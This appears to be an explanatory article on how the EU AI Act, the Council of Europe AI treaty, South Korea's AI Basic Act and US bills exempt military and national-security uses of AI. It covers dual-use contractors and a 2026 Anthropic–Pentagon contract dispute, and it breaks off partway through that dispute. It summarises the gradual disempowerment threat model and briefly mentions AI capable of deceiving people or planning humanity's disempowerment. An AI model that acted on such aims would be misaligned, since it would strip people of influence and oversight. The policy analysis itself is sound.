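# Military and National-Security Exemptions in Limits on AI Delegation

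## Why limits on AI leave out armed forces and intelligence services

Recent laws and treaties that limit what people may hand over to artificial intelligence (AI) usually do not bind armed forces or intelligence services. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, leaves out systems that serve "exclusively" military, defence or national-security purposes. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* discusses this exclusion. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a state that joins need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules outside the leading AI powers,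 reports similar exemptions across its sample.

### Delegation, exemption and holdout

Delegation means having an AI system make a decision or perform a task in place of people. A bank delegates loan decisions if it lets software approve or refuse loans, but not if a loan officer reads the software's score and then decides, though the distinction is less clear once the officer stops disagreeing with the score. The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's treaty (2024) lists creditworthiness, welfare benefits, staff recruitment and border control among the fields where AI is in use or could be soon.

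An exemption is a clause that excludes certain conduct or actors from a rule that would otherwise apply. For example, a town might close its centre to traffic but let delivery vans in before ten in the morning. A military exemption, in the broad sense, covers defence, intelligence and national-security uses, although lawyers often treat these separately.

A holdout is an actor whose freedom from a limit makes others lose more by keeping to it, even if the holdout means them no harm. Suppose all but one of a town's bakers agree to close on Sundays. The remaining baker takes customers from the rest, so closing costs them more than it would if everyone had joined.

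### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by machines. It argues that governments look after their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, work in the economy and the administration, and serve as soldiers. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, it holds that this need pushed rulers towards public schooling and wider political rights, because they required a skilled workforce and a motivated army. Dictatorships also depend on people, at least on those who staff the security services.

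AI loosens these ties. If AI systems do much of the work, they generate much of the tax revenue, and the government has less reason to care whether the population is educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can ignore its taxpayers because it has hardly any. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI early, but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries support a narrower claim, closer to what Kulveit and colleagues wrote, that a government with its own income can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and comes under less pressure to share power.

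The tie between states and soldiers is the most relevant to the military exemption. A human security force checks a government in two ways. The government cannot badly mistreat the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and autonomous military units weaken both checks and make protest easier to predict and shut down.

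A government that foresees these effects and keeps people in their posts still risks falling behind states that give AI more power over defence, economic development or regulation. Kulveit and colleagues name military applications among the areas where moving first brings an advantage. They quote the political scientist MacInnes and co-authors, who wrote that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Competition also weakens legal limits. The more benefit a limit rules out, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and if only some countries adopt it, the most powerful economies may end up being those where the population has the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

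This can happen even if every AI system obeys. Researchers call a system aligned when it does what its designers or users want, and much safety work aims at that. But suppose a tax authority's system assesses every return correctly, a ministry's system drafts the regulations the minister asked for, and a general's drones follow every lawful order. Each owner is satisfied, yet the state as a whole needs fewer people than before, and nobody decided that it should. In the armed forces, reliable obedience may even make matters worse, because soldiers' ability to refuse orders was one of the protections.

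The argument combines several plausible mechanisms and supports them with history and analogy. Kulveit and colleagues left measuring how far any state's dependence on its citizens has fallen to future work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This objection is stronger against the endpoint, a permanent loss of human influence, than against the early steps, since an army could stop needing most of its recruits with much less progress than that. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, list gradual disempowerment among the military risks that arms control should address. They also concede that researchers have not fully understood or formally defined the new class of problems that military AI brings.

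### The reasons for exempting defence

Governments and drafters defend the exemption on four grounds: sovereignty, secrecy, the existing law of war, and the need to win signatures.

The argument from sovereignty is partly legal and partly political. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the EU's legislators relied on that provision in Recital 24 of the AI Act. The Council of Europe had even less freedom to regulate, because its founding statute puts national defence outside its scope, and the drafters of its AI treaty borrowed the statute's language. The political argument is that a country's own people bear the loss when it loses a war, so a government that answers to them should choose how to defend it. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) attributes the strengthened exclusion to the member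 governments, acting through the Council of the EU, which wanted to protect national powers and the Union's strategic autonomy. These are good reasons for the EU and the Council of Europe to leave military and national-security uses of AI to their member states, but they give a national parliament no reason to exempt its own army, since it already has the authority those bodies lack.

Secrecy is harder to answer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why states go on arming when an agreed limit would leave both sides better off. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, they argue, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. The trouble is what else the inspectors learn. In their formal model one state may arm and another may monitor it, and a deal has to meet two conditions:

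- Monitoring must expose cheating often enough that secret arming does not pay.
- What monitoring reveals must not give the monitoring state so large a military advantage that it would rather break the deal and exploit what it knows.

Sometimes no level of inspection can verify an arms agreement without also exposing a state's military weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War. The government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the building of large warships, which each side could check through espionage. Together with the Cold War, these cases account for almost 40 per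 cent of all global arming in the past two centuries.

AI makes the trade-off more severe. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma that dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, creates for arms control. States want to curb costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection on rivalry over very advanced AI, Vaynman and Volpe place the technology in an arms-control "dead zone". Military and civilian systems are often functionally identical, so anyone checking the military ones would also have to look into a country's economic secrets.

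A domestic AI law does not bring in foreign inspectors, but it may require documentation and public registers, which rivals can read. That supports private inspection by officials with security clearance, but it does not obviously support having no inspection. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, argues that military AI differs from AI in the boardroom because secrecy is the default and others bear the consequences. Secrecy also makes the rules hard to study. The survey of twenty jurisdictions left defence out of its count partly because governments often do not publish their rules for defence AI, and an outsider cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist.

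Defenders of the exemption can also point out that armed forces already have their own body of law. International humanitarian law, the law of war, obliges them to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military gain. A product-safety regulation is a poor fit for weapons because it treats injury as a defect, and weapons are designed to injure. The EU's legislators called international law "the more appropriate legal framework". A service exempt from an AI law is also still bound by other law. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 resolution in which the UN General Assembly acknowledged that humanitarian law should apply throughout the life cycle of military AI. Argüello (2026) cites a later resolution that also names the UN Charter and human rights law. The Council of Europe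 notes in its report that, under human-rights treaties, national-security measures that interfere with rights still need a legal basis and must be necessary and proportionate.

The law of war restrains what force does to people, but it contains no general duty to keep people working as soldiers, clerks or analysts, which is the concern of the gradual disempowerment argument. Mishra and colleagues observe that there is also no global agreement on military AI as such, only overlapping sets of non-binding principles. In its critique *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asks why being intended for military use should exempt a system entirely from impact assessment and minimum transparency. The question is strongest for systems that never fire a weapon, such as software that selects recruits or sorts intercepted messages.

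One reason for the exemptions is diplomatic, since a treaty needs signatures. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the Council of Europe negotiations, partly from interviews, and found a tension between making the provisions precise and demanding and getting many states to join. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, pressed for flexibility, especially on private companies. Germany, France and the European Commission were among those that put wide participation ahead of ambition. This carried little risk for them because the AI Act would bind EU members anyway.

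The strongest form of this argument is that a looser treaty can bring the main military powers' welfare offices and ordinary police work under common rules, and later negotiators can extend it. If those powers refuse to join a stricter treaty, even this work stays outside the rules. Hoxtell concludes that the exemptions for national security and for much of the private sector will probably make the treaty less effective, but that the same compromises made it accessible to more states. The treaty's future value depends on ratification beyond Europe, and the compromises will have achieved very little if the states they were meant to attract never ratify.

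### Exemptions by purpose, by owner and by emergency

Both the AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty exempt activities by purpose, much as an ambulance may pass a red light on its way to a patient but not on its way to get fuel. The exemption applies whoever carries out the activity, so a private contractor can benefit as well as a ministry. If an army lends a military system to the police or to a relief operation, even temporarily, the exemption lapses and the system comes under the AI Act.

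An embassy car, by contrast, is protected because of who owns it. The host country generally cannot force the embassy to pay a parking fine, whether the driver was attending a summit or buying groceries. In a treaty, this kind of exemption is called an immunity clause, an article that excludes state-owned craft from the treaty's rules. A warship under such a clause is exempt on a routine voyage as well as in battle.

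A government can also grant an exemption because of an emergency. During a fuel shortage, for example, it may let lorry drivers work longer hours than the law normally allows. Lawyers call this kind of temporary, legally authorised departure from a rule a derogation. The rule binds everyone in ordinary times, and the government has to justify setting it aside.

Each kind of exemption can grow in a different way. Officials can widen a purpose-based exemption by describing more of their work as national security. An immunity covers more as the state acquires more of whatever the clause names, and a derogation lasts as long as a government can keep renewing it.

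### Two open questions

The exemption may leave the most competitive domain free of limits on AI delegation. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think military competition is that intense, since a state that loses a military contest may lose everything else with it. But states disappear much less often than firms fail, and an army can go decades without a serious test of its methods. Armed forces also impose limits on themselves, which may or may not hold under pressure.

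A hospital does not compete with an air force, so an exempt military puts less obvious pressure on civilian sectors to automate than a baker who opens on Sundays puts on other bakers. Any such pressure has to come through money, suppliers, staff, or a government's fear that a slower economy means a weaker defence. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes one such channel, in which civilian advances gain military importance as AI becomes central to warfare, and governments may restrict the movement of researchers, research and AI services. These restrictions could slow civilian automation as easily as speed it up. Influence also runs in the opposite direction, because private companies lead in AI and armed forces license their models. Military automation pulls civilian sectors along only if it puts civilian employers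 or agencies that keep people in a task at a greater disadvantage.

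## How AI laws and bills word the exemption

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act contains the military exemption, and Recital 24 gives the reasons for it. Recitals, the paragraphs in an EU law's preamble, can help courts interpret its articles but cannot override them. Mishcon's *Article 2 Scope*, a law firm's online edition of the Act, prints the two together. Article 2(3) has separate provisions on member states' powers, AI systems, and the output of systems located abroad.

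### Article 2(3) phrase by phrase

The provision on powers keeps the Act out of areas that EU law does not govern and preserves member states' legal powers, or "competences", over national security. It does not depend on a system's purpose or contain the word "exclusively", so a government could try to invoke it for a system with mixed uses by arguing that the Act's requirements would hamper its security service. However, the clause on competences names only national security and protects only bodies that a member state has "entrusted" with the task.

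The main exemption, the provision on systems, covers AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Because of the words "where and in so far", the same product can be exempt in one case and subject to the Act in another. If an army field hospital and a city hospital run the same software to decide which patients to treat first, the Act applies only to the city hospital's use.

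The Act puts some duties on providers, who develop or sell a system, and others on deployers, who use it. An army that buys a commercial product and uses it "with or without modification" can claim the exemption for that use, but the seller cannot claim it because it sold the product to civilian customers too.

The word "exclusively" therefore restricts sellers more than it restricts the armed forces. Under Recital 24 of the AI Act, a provider that sells a system for both an exempt purpose and another one, such as law enforcement, must comply with the Act, but the armed forces may still use that system for defence without complying. The recital doesn't require companies that supply both markets to develop separate systems, although Verfassungsblog concludes that they will have to develop at least two, one compliant and one not. A company can sell one compliant system to everybody, and has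 good reason to unless the army wants something that the Act forbids or the paperwork would reveal too much.

The words "regardless of the type of entity" bring private contractors under the exemption, and a company is covered here even if no state has entrusted it with a task. This is broader than earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which confined the national-security exception to governments' own activities.

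The provision on output deals with systems outside the EU. The Act normally applies to a foreign company if its system's output is intended for use in the EU. But if an American company runs a system in the United States and sends a European navy a list of suspicious ships, the Act does not apply, as long as the navy uses the list only for defence.

Article 2(3) exempts AI "systems" and does not mention models, although the exemption for scientific research in the same article covers "AI systems or AI models". The difference could matter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products, because the Act sets separate duties for companies that offer them. The wording suggests that a company selling such a model in the EU keeps those duties even if it also sells to armies. A company that supplied a model only to an intelligence service would have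 a better case for exemption, but it would have to rely on the provision on powers.

### What an exempt system escapes

An exempt system is not subject to the AI Act's bans or to its duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 5 bans practices such as building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. High-risk systems include many that employers use in recruitment and that authorities use in welfare, border control and policing. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, and design each system to log its operation and allow human oversight. They must also assess whether it meets the requirements and attach the CE marking, which declares that a product complies with EU rules. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, and some must assess its effects on fundamental rights.

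Article 14, on human oversight, is the closest the Act comes to a limit on delegation. It requires systems to be designed so that people can understand their output, disregard it and stop them. An organisation can still hand over most of a task, and an official who approves every recommendation may satisfy much of the article. An exempt army is therefore free of the duty to keep someone able to intervene, but the Act has no general limit on automation that would otherwise apply to it. The exemption thus removes less protection against gradual disempowerment than its breadth suggests.

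Other laws replace some of the requirements that the exemption removes. Constantino and van der Linden (2025) give the example of the Netherlands in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*. The country's 2017 law on the intelligence services requires accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithmic models, which arguably comes close to the AI Act's own requirements on oversight and reliability. The two researchers are less confident about countries whose services have a questionable record, and they criticise the Act for letting each state set its own standards. According to Verfassungsblog, data-protection law also covers an exempt system if the personal data came from a private company, such as an internet provider, or from the police.

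When use for another purpose ends the exemption, Recital 24 makes the new user, not the original developer, responsible for compliance. Constantino and van der Linden expect military systems to be used in police work, in prisons and during riots, where they would probably count as high-risk and need the CE marking. They ask what guarantees that anyone will comply. A police force could also struggle to comply because it would need technical documentation that the developer had no duty to write and that the army may have classified.

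### How the clause grew

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act exempted only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year Slovenia, then chairing the Council of the EU, circulated a compromise text that extended the exemption to "military or national security purposes". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper that seven other organisations endorsed, compares the two versions and proposes a third.

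The paper objects that nobody had defined "military purposes". The Treaty on European Union mentions military assets, means, capabilities and expenditures, but not purposes. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked whether a force on a peacekeeping mission serves a military purpose when it scans a crowd with software that recognises faces and emotions, and whether the answer changes if civilian staff on the same mission operate the software. It also asked about companies that develop a product before any government has ordered it.

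The paper objected more strongly to "national security", arguing that nobody can define in advance a technology that serves national security exclusively, because the same system can help investigate a drug gang or a bomb threat. Its example was Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally a national-security tool, but authorities allegedly also used and abused it in law enforcement. The paper also warned that governments could revive a system the Act bans if they declared it necessary for national security.

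The organisations proposed limiting the military exemption to operations that military forces carry out under the EU's common foreign and security policy. They opposed a blanket exemption for national security. Governments would have had to show that each exemption was strictly necessary and proportionate, and EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, would still have applied. The national-security proposal was clear enough to work as a legal test. The military proposal was less convincing because it suited EU missions better than a national army defending its own territory.

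The EU's legislators did not adopt these limits. They settled the exemption's final wording late in the negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. As Verfassungsblog points out, it repeats almost word for word a clause that member states had already sought in 2021 for the ePrivacy Regulation, a failed proposal for a law on the confidentiality of communications.

The final clause adds defence and national security to the exemption in the Commission's proposal, and expressly includes private companies and output from abroad. It also narrows the exemption in one respect. The proposal exempted systems "developed or used" for the military, so a system built for an army arguably stayed exempt after the police took it over. The final article drops "developed" and exempts a system only "in so far" as its purpose qualifies, so the police can no longer rely on the army's exemption. The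 change does not stop an intelligence service from using a banned system itself, which worried campaigners more.

### Defence and national security in the Council of Europe treaty

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty treats national security and national defence differently. A state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national-security interests, but it may choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services. The exemption comes with an understanding that these activities will be consistent with international law, including human-rights obligations, and will respect the state's democratic institutions and processes.

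Matters relating to national defence, by contrast, "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. This exclusion is automatic and unconditional, although international law still applies to armed forces independently of the treaty. The boundary between national security and defence matters most for military intelligence. If a defence ministry's interception unit uses AI to sort citizens' messages, the government must meet the conditions of the national-security exemption unless it can describe the work as defence.

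A December 2023 draft of the treaty, which Constantino and van der Linden discuss, had a narrower exemption that covered only AI protecting "essential" national-security interests. The final treaty omits the word "essential". According to Verfassungsblog, the exemption is hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every member of the Council of Europe, contains no such exclusion for national security.

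On national security, the treaty is nonetheless stricter than the AI Act, which attaches no condition to an exempt use. The difference is limited, because "with the understanding that" is weaker than a direct command and states that rely on the exemption are already bound by the human-rights obligations it mentions. The reference to democratic institutions adds more than the reference to human rights, since a government could follow many human-rights rules while using surveillance to weaken its parliament or the opposition.

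### South Korea and other middle powers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree. Unlike the European clause, this requires the executive to define the exempt category, so an agency cannot simply rely on its own view of whether its AI qualifies. A decree is easier to examine than an agency's private judgement, but the president can widen the category without a vote in parliament.

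The Korean exemption also depends on what a system was developed for. Read strictly, it does not cover a commercial language model that the army adopts, because the model was not developed solely for defence. The AI Act's exemption does cover such a model, because it applies to systems used "with or without modification". As armed forces buy more of their AI from commercial suppliers, this difference will matter more than the shared reference to defence and security.

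Military and national-security exemptions are common among the jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which covers the EU and nineteen governments, from Brazil and Kenya to Japan and the United Kingdom. The survey does not count the exemptions or compare their wording, so it does not show whether they are alike. It excludes all defence and national-security instruments, partly because of secrecy and partly because armed forces often come under a separate legal regime, so its results describe only civilian rules.

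A military exemption often gives an army almost nothing, because the civilian rules are voluntary. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the survey are in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The exemption becomes more valuable as civilian rules become stricter, and governments may then defend it more firmly.

Prohibitions in the sample also target uses of AI nearly four times as often as capabilities. Drafters can easily exempt defence from a rule about uses by listing it among the permitted purposes. A ban on a capability applies before anyone has chosen a purpose, so drafters who want to exempt the military have to decide who may possess the capability.

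### Bills to slow or ban advanced AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It has not become law. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, "no person or entity" could develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or one capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

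The bill also covers less advanced systems. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that work on systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a department charter to build or sell such systems.

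The summary by Sanders and Casar lists no exemption for armed forces, intelligence agencies or government laboratories, but this does not settle whether the ban would bind them. American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" is a broader word, and Congress can override the presumption by defining its terms. The sponsors compare the bill's prison sentences of up to 20 years with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison gives little reason to think the ban would cover the government's own projects, since American law forbids private persons to make nuclear weapons while the government makes its own.

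Armed forces want several of the banned traits. These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the capacity to deceive people, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. Reason adds the ability to hack into computers, which would be of obvious use to a military cyber unit. If the ban bound the government, it would restrict the American military far more than the AI Act restricts any European army. If it did not, the government could become the only lawful developer of such systems. Even then, the ban would slow the military down, because private companies build the leading models and a company working for the Pentagon is still a "person or entity".

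Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed controls that stop short of a ban. The proposals in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, included mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities and a legal power for the government to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November 2026 plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would extend that power to risky training. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

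It is unclear whether the plan or the draft bill would apply to a model that the Defense Department trained for itself. Both rely on the government to restrain companies. If the government were the developer, it would have to block its own project, and under the draft bill it would have to go to court to do so. A law designed this way could leave military developers largely unrestrained even without a military exemption.

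Members of Congress have also proposed separate bills on military AI. The summary in the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, begins by urging the Defense Department to adopt AI "at speed and at scale". The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand on the department's use of AI, went to the Committee on Armed Services. Separate bills can suit the subject better than a general law, but they make it easier for legislators drafting a general law to leave defence to other bills.

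The table covers the texts whose terms are clear enough to compare. Neither the AI Act nor the Council of Europe treaty requires a state to report when it relies on an exemption.

| Text | What is exempt | Who decides | What duty remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes; member states' powers over national security | The article names nobody; the Commission and national authorities oversee its application, and courts can review it | None under the Act while the use is exempt; the Act applies once someone uses the system for another purpose |
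| Council of Europe treaty, national security | Activities that protect a state's national-security interests | Each state | Consistency with international law, including human rights, and respect for democratic institutions |
| Council of Europe treaty, national defence | All matters relating to national defence | The treaty itself excludes them | None under the treaty |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security | The president, by decree | None under the Act |
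| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | The sponsors' summary lists no exemption | Courts, if a federal agency disputed that it was a "person or entity" | The full ban, for anyone it binds |

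## Dual-use systems and contractors: who decides what counts as military

The AI Act's exemption covers only systems that are "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so the status of a dual-use system depends on someone's judgement about its purpose. The seller makes that judgement first, then the buyer, and a regulator or a court may review it later.

### The test at sale, in use and after a transfer

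The test has three steps:

1. At the sale, the provider's stated purpose counts. The Act takes it from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A company that offers target-recognition software only to armed forces is exempt. If its brochure also offers the software to police forces, the company has to make it comply.
2. In use, the buyer's purpose counts, whatever the seller stated.
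3. When someone uses the system for another purpose, the exemption ends for that use, and the new user has to make sure that the system complies.

Nobody has to ask permission to rely on the exemption, and Verfassungsblog warns that national authorities may differ considerably in how they police it.

Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, interviewed lawyers and campaigners about systems that move from military to civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi objected that assessing a system after the move is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected their data or what assumptions they built in. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify pointed out that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards. Both may be right, since a military certificate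 might show that a camera system detects people approaching a base at night, but not that it is equally accurate across ethnic groups at a border crossing.

Some companies make systems with both military and civilian uses. The Spanish firm Indra markets its IndraMind system for critical defence operations and for civil infrastructure. The German firm Hensoldt makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft, although it told Besliu that nobody had deployed them for civilian purposes. Both firms take part in AI projects that the European Defence Fund pays for, and no EU institution has the authority to track a system after such a project ends. If either firm sells a civilian version, it has to comply in full and the sale leaves a record, but if an army lends a system to a police force, there may be no record that outsiders can see.

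Moving a system from civilian to military use is much easier, since the army's use is exempt from the first day. Civilian users of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the provider, but an exempt army need not. As a result, the provider may never hear of a fault that appears at a field hospital and could also harm civilian patients.

### One model, three buyers

Suppose a company sells the same general-purpose AI model to a defence ministry, a border agency and a hospital in the EU. The ministry uses it to summarise intelligence reports, the border agency to assess which travellers pose a security risk, and the hospital to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

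Some duties apply to the model itself, and the company has them whoever its customers are. It must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces these duties.

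Other duties depend on what each buyer does with the model:

| Buyer and use | Status under the AI Act | Duties of whoever provides the finished system | Duties of the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry: summarising intelligence reports | Exempt | None | None |
| Border agency: assessing travellers' security risk | High-risk | Manage risks, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, assess conformity | Appoint competent overseers, keep logs, assess effects on fundamental rights, register the use in a non-public part of the EU database |
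| Hospital: ranking emergency patients | High-risk | As for the border agency, and medical-device law may apply too | Appoint competent overseers, keep logs and, if it provides a public service, assess effects on fundamental rights |

The provider of the finished system can be a different organisation from the company that made the model. If the hospital's own staff turn a general chatbot into a triage tool, the Act treats the hospital as the provider, and it takes on the longer list of duties. Most of these duties do not apply if the staff use the chatbot only to draft letters, because that use is not high-risk.

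The company might also train a separate version for the ministry alone. If the ministry then lends that version to the border agency, the agency has to make it comply, and will probably have documentation that describes only the general model.

A government could try to avoid the problem by declaring the border agency's work a matter of national security. Verfassungsblog reports that campaigners fear this use of the exemption. Whether it would succeed depends largely on how the EU's Court of Justice distinguishes national security from public security.

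### National security and public security in EU case law

The Court decided two leading cases on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned British rules that required telecommunications companies to give intelligence agencies bulk records of customers' communications. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that required companies to retain such records. Governments argued that EU privacy law could not apply because national security was their own responsibility.

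The Court rejected the argument and held that whether EU privacy law applies depends on who handles the data. If an intelligence agency intercepts messages with its own equipment and places no duty on a company, EU privacy law does not apply, although the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights still do. If the state makes a telephone company store or hand over its customers' data, EU law applies and the courts can review the order. EU law already regulates how telephone companies treat this data, so a government order to treat it differently is an exception to those rules and must meet the conditions they set for exceptions.

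*La Quadrature du Net* also defined national security as covering the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including the prevention of activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. Public security covers serious crime and the general risk of disturbances. Under the 2020 ruling, a state facing a serious present or foreseeable threat to national security may order companies to retain everyone's communications records for a limited time, subject to independent review, but it may not do so merely to fight crime.

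Under this definition, routine border checks concern public security. A specific warning that an armed group is about to cross might bring some of the border agency's work under national security for as long as the threat lasts. According to Verfassungsblog, the distinction may not be workable for AI. Other EU law describes public security in nearly the same terms, and police and intelligence services increasingly work together. A seller also has to know a product's status when it goes on the market, long before anyone can tell whether a future threat will be specific or general.

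### Whether the case law limits the AI Act's exemption

Article 2(3) exempts private contractors as well as the state. According to Verfassungsblog, this arguably contravenes the 2020 rulings. Verfassungsblog regards the case law as part of primary law, which ranks above ordinary EU legislation. If the Court agreed, a contractor could lose the exemption even for purely military or intelligence work.

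That outcome seems unlikely. In 2020 the Court was interpreting privacy legislation that already covered telephone companies and allowed exceptions only under certain conditions. The AI Act has never covered the exempt contractors, because EU legislators chose to leave them out when they could have included them. The Court held that a government cannot escape an applicable EU law simply by invoking national security. That ruling does not require legislators to regulate every company that works for an army.

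Two parts of the reasoning carry over more easily. The Court reads security exceptions to EU law strictly, so it would probably not accept a government's unsupported claim that ordinary border control is a matter of national security. The 2020 rulings also still govern data protection, so a contractor that runs face-recognition software for an intelligence service on pictures from a social network may have to answer to a data-protection authority.

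No ruling on Article 2(3) has settled these points. In the meantime, according to Verfassungsblog, much will probably depend on what companies decide to build, and a product designed solely for national security to avoid the Act might not be profitable. That is plausible for a large general-purpose model, because civilian customers help pay for its training, but less plausible for a small company whose only customers are intelligence services.

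### Civilian rules that reach into defence

Defence officials worry about the opposite problem, that civilian rules will restrict them despite the exemption. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, Cheverton (2025) argues that exemptions for dual-use technology are porous at best. Civilian law can affect defence through its influence on the market for AI products, through judges' interpretation of it, and through the cost or risk it adds to development.

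The model with three buyers shows the first effect. If the Commission required the company to change its general-purpose model, the defence ministry would probably receive the changed model too, although its own use is exempt. Cheverton gives further examples:

- Limits on AI in domestic policing could shrink the market for surveillance tools, so that intelligence services pay more for them.
- A public register of civilian models could help an adversary who knows that a military system is built on one of them.
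- Privacy and copyright law could restrict the data available for training.
- Rules on moving data across borders could make it harder for allies to develop systems together.

Cheverton recommends that armed forces adopt civilian technical standards and safety tools where possible, partly to save money and partly because military and civilian aircraft may have to share airspace. The paper does not conclude that armed forces need wider exemptions in every case. It also urges defence officials and their suppliers to join debates on civilian rules, which they have largely left to others.

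PrimerAI, an AI company with defence customers, sponsored the paper, and most of the effects it lists are possibilities that nobody has measured. The mechanism is still credible because armed forces buy from the same few companies as everyone else. It can benefit the public, as when a safety test required for civilian customers also protects soldiers. But if defence ministries follow Cheverton's advice, they may also press for looser civilian rules to keep their supplies cheap, which would extend their influence to systems the military exemption doesn't cover.

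### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

A supplier can also use its contracts to limit how the military uses its AI. A dispute in 2026 tested how well such limits hold. It was between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the department allowed work such as foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out two uses:

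- mass surveillance of Americans
- "lethal autonomous warfare", broadly the use of AI to select and attack targets without further human action

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department demanded that Anthropic remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on these two uses. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add similar wording to every contract it uses to buy AI services.

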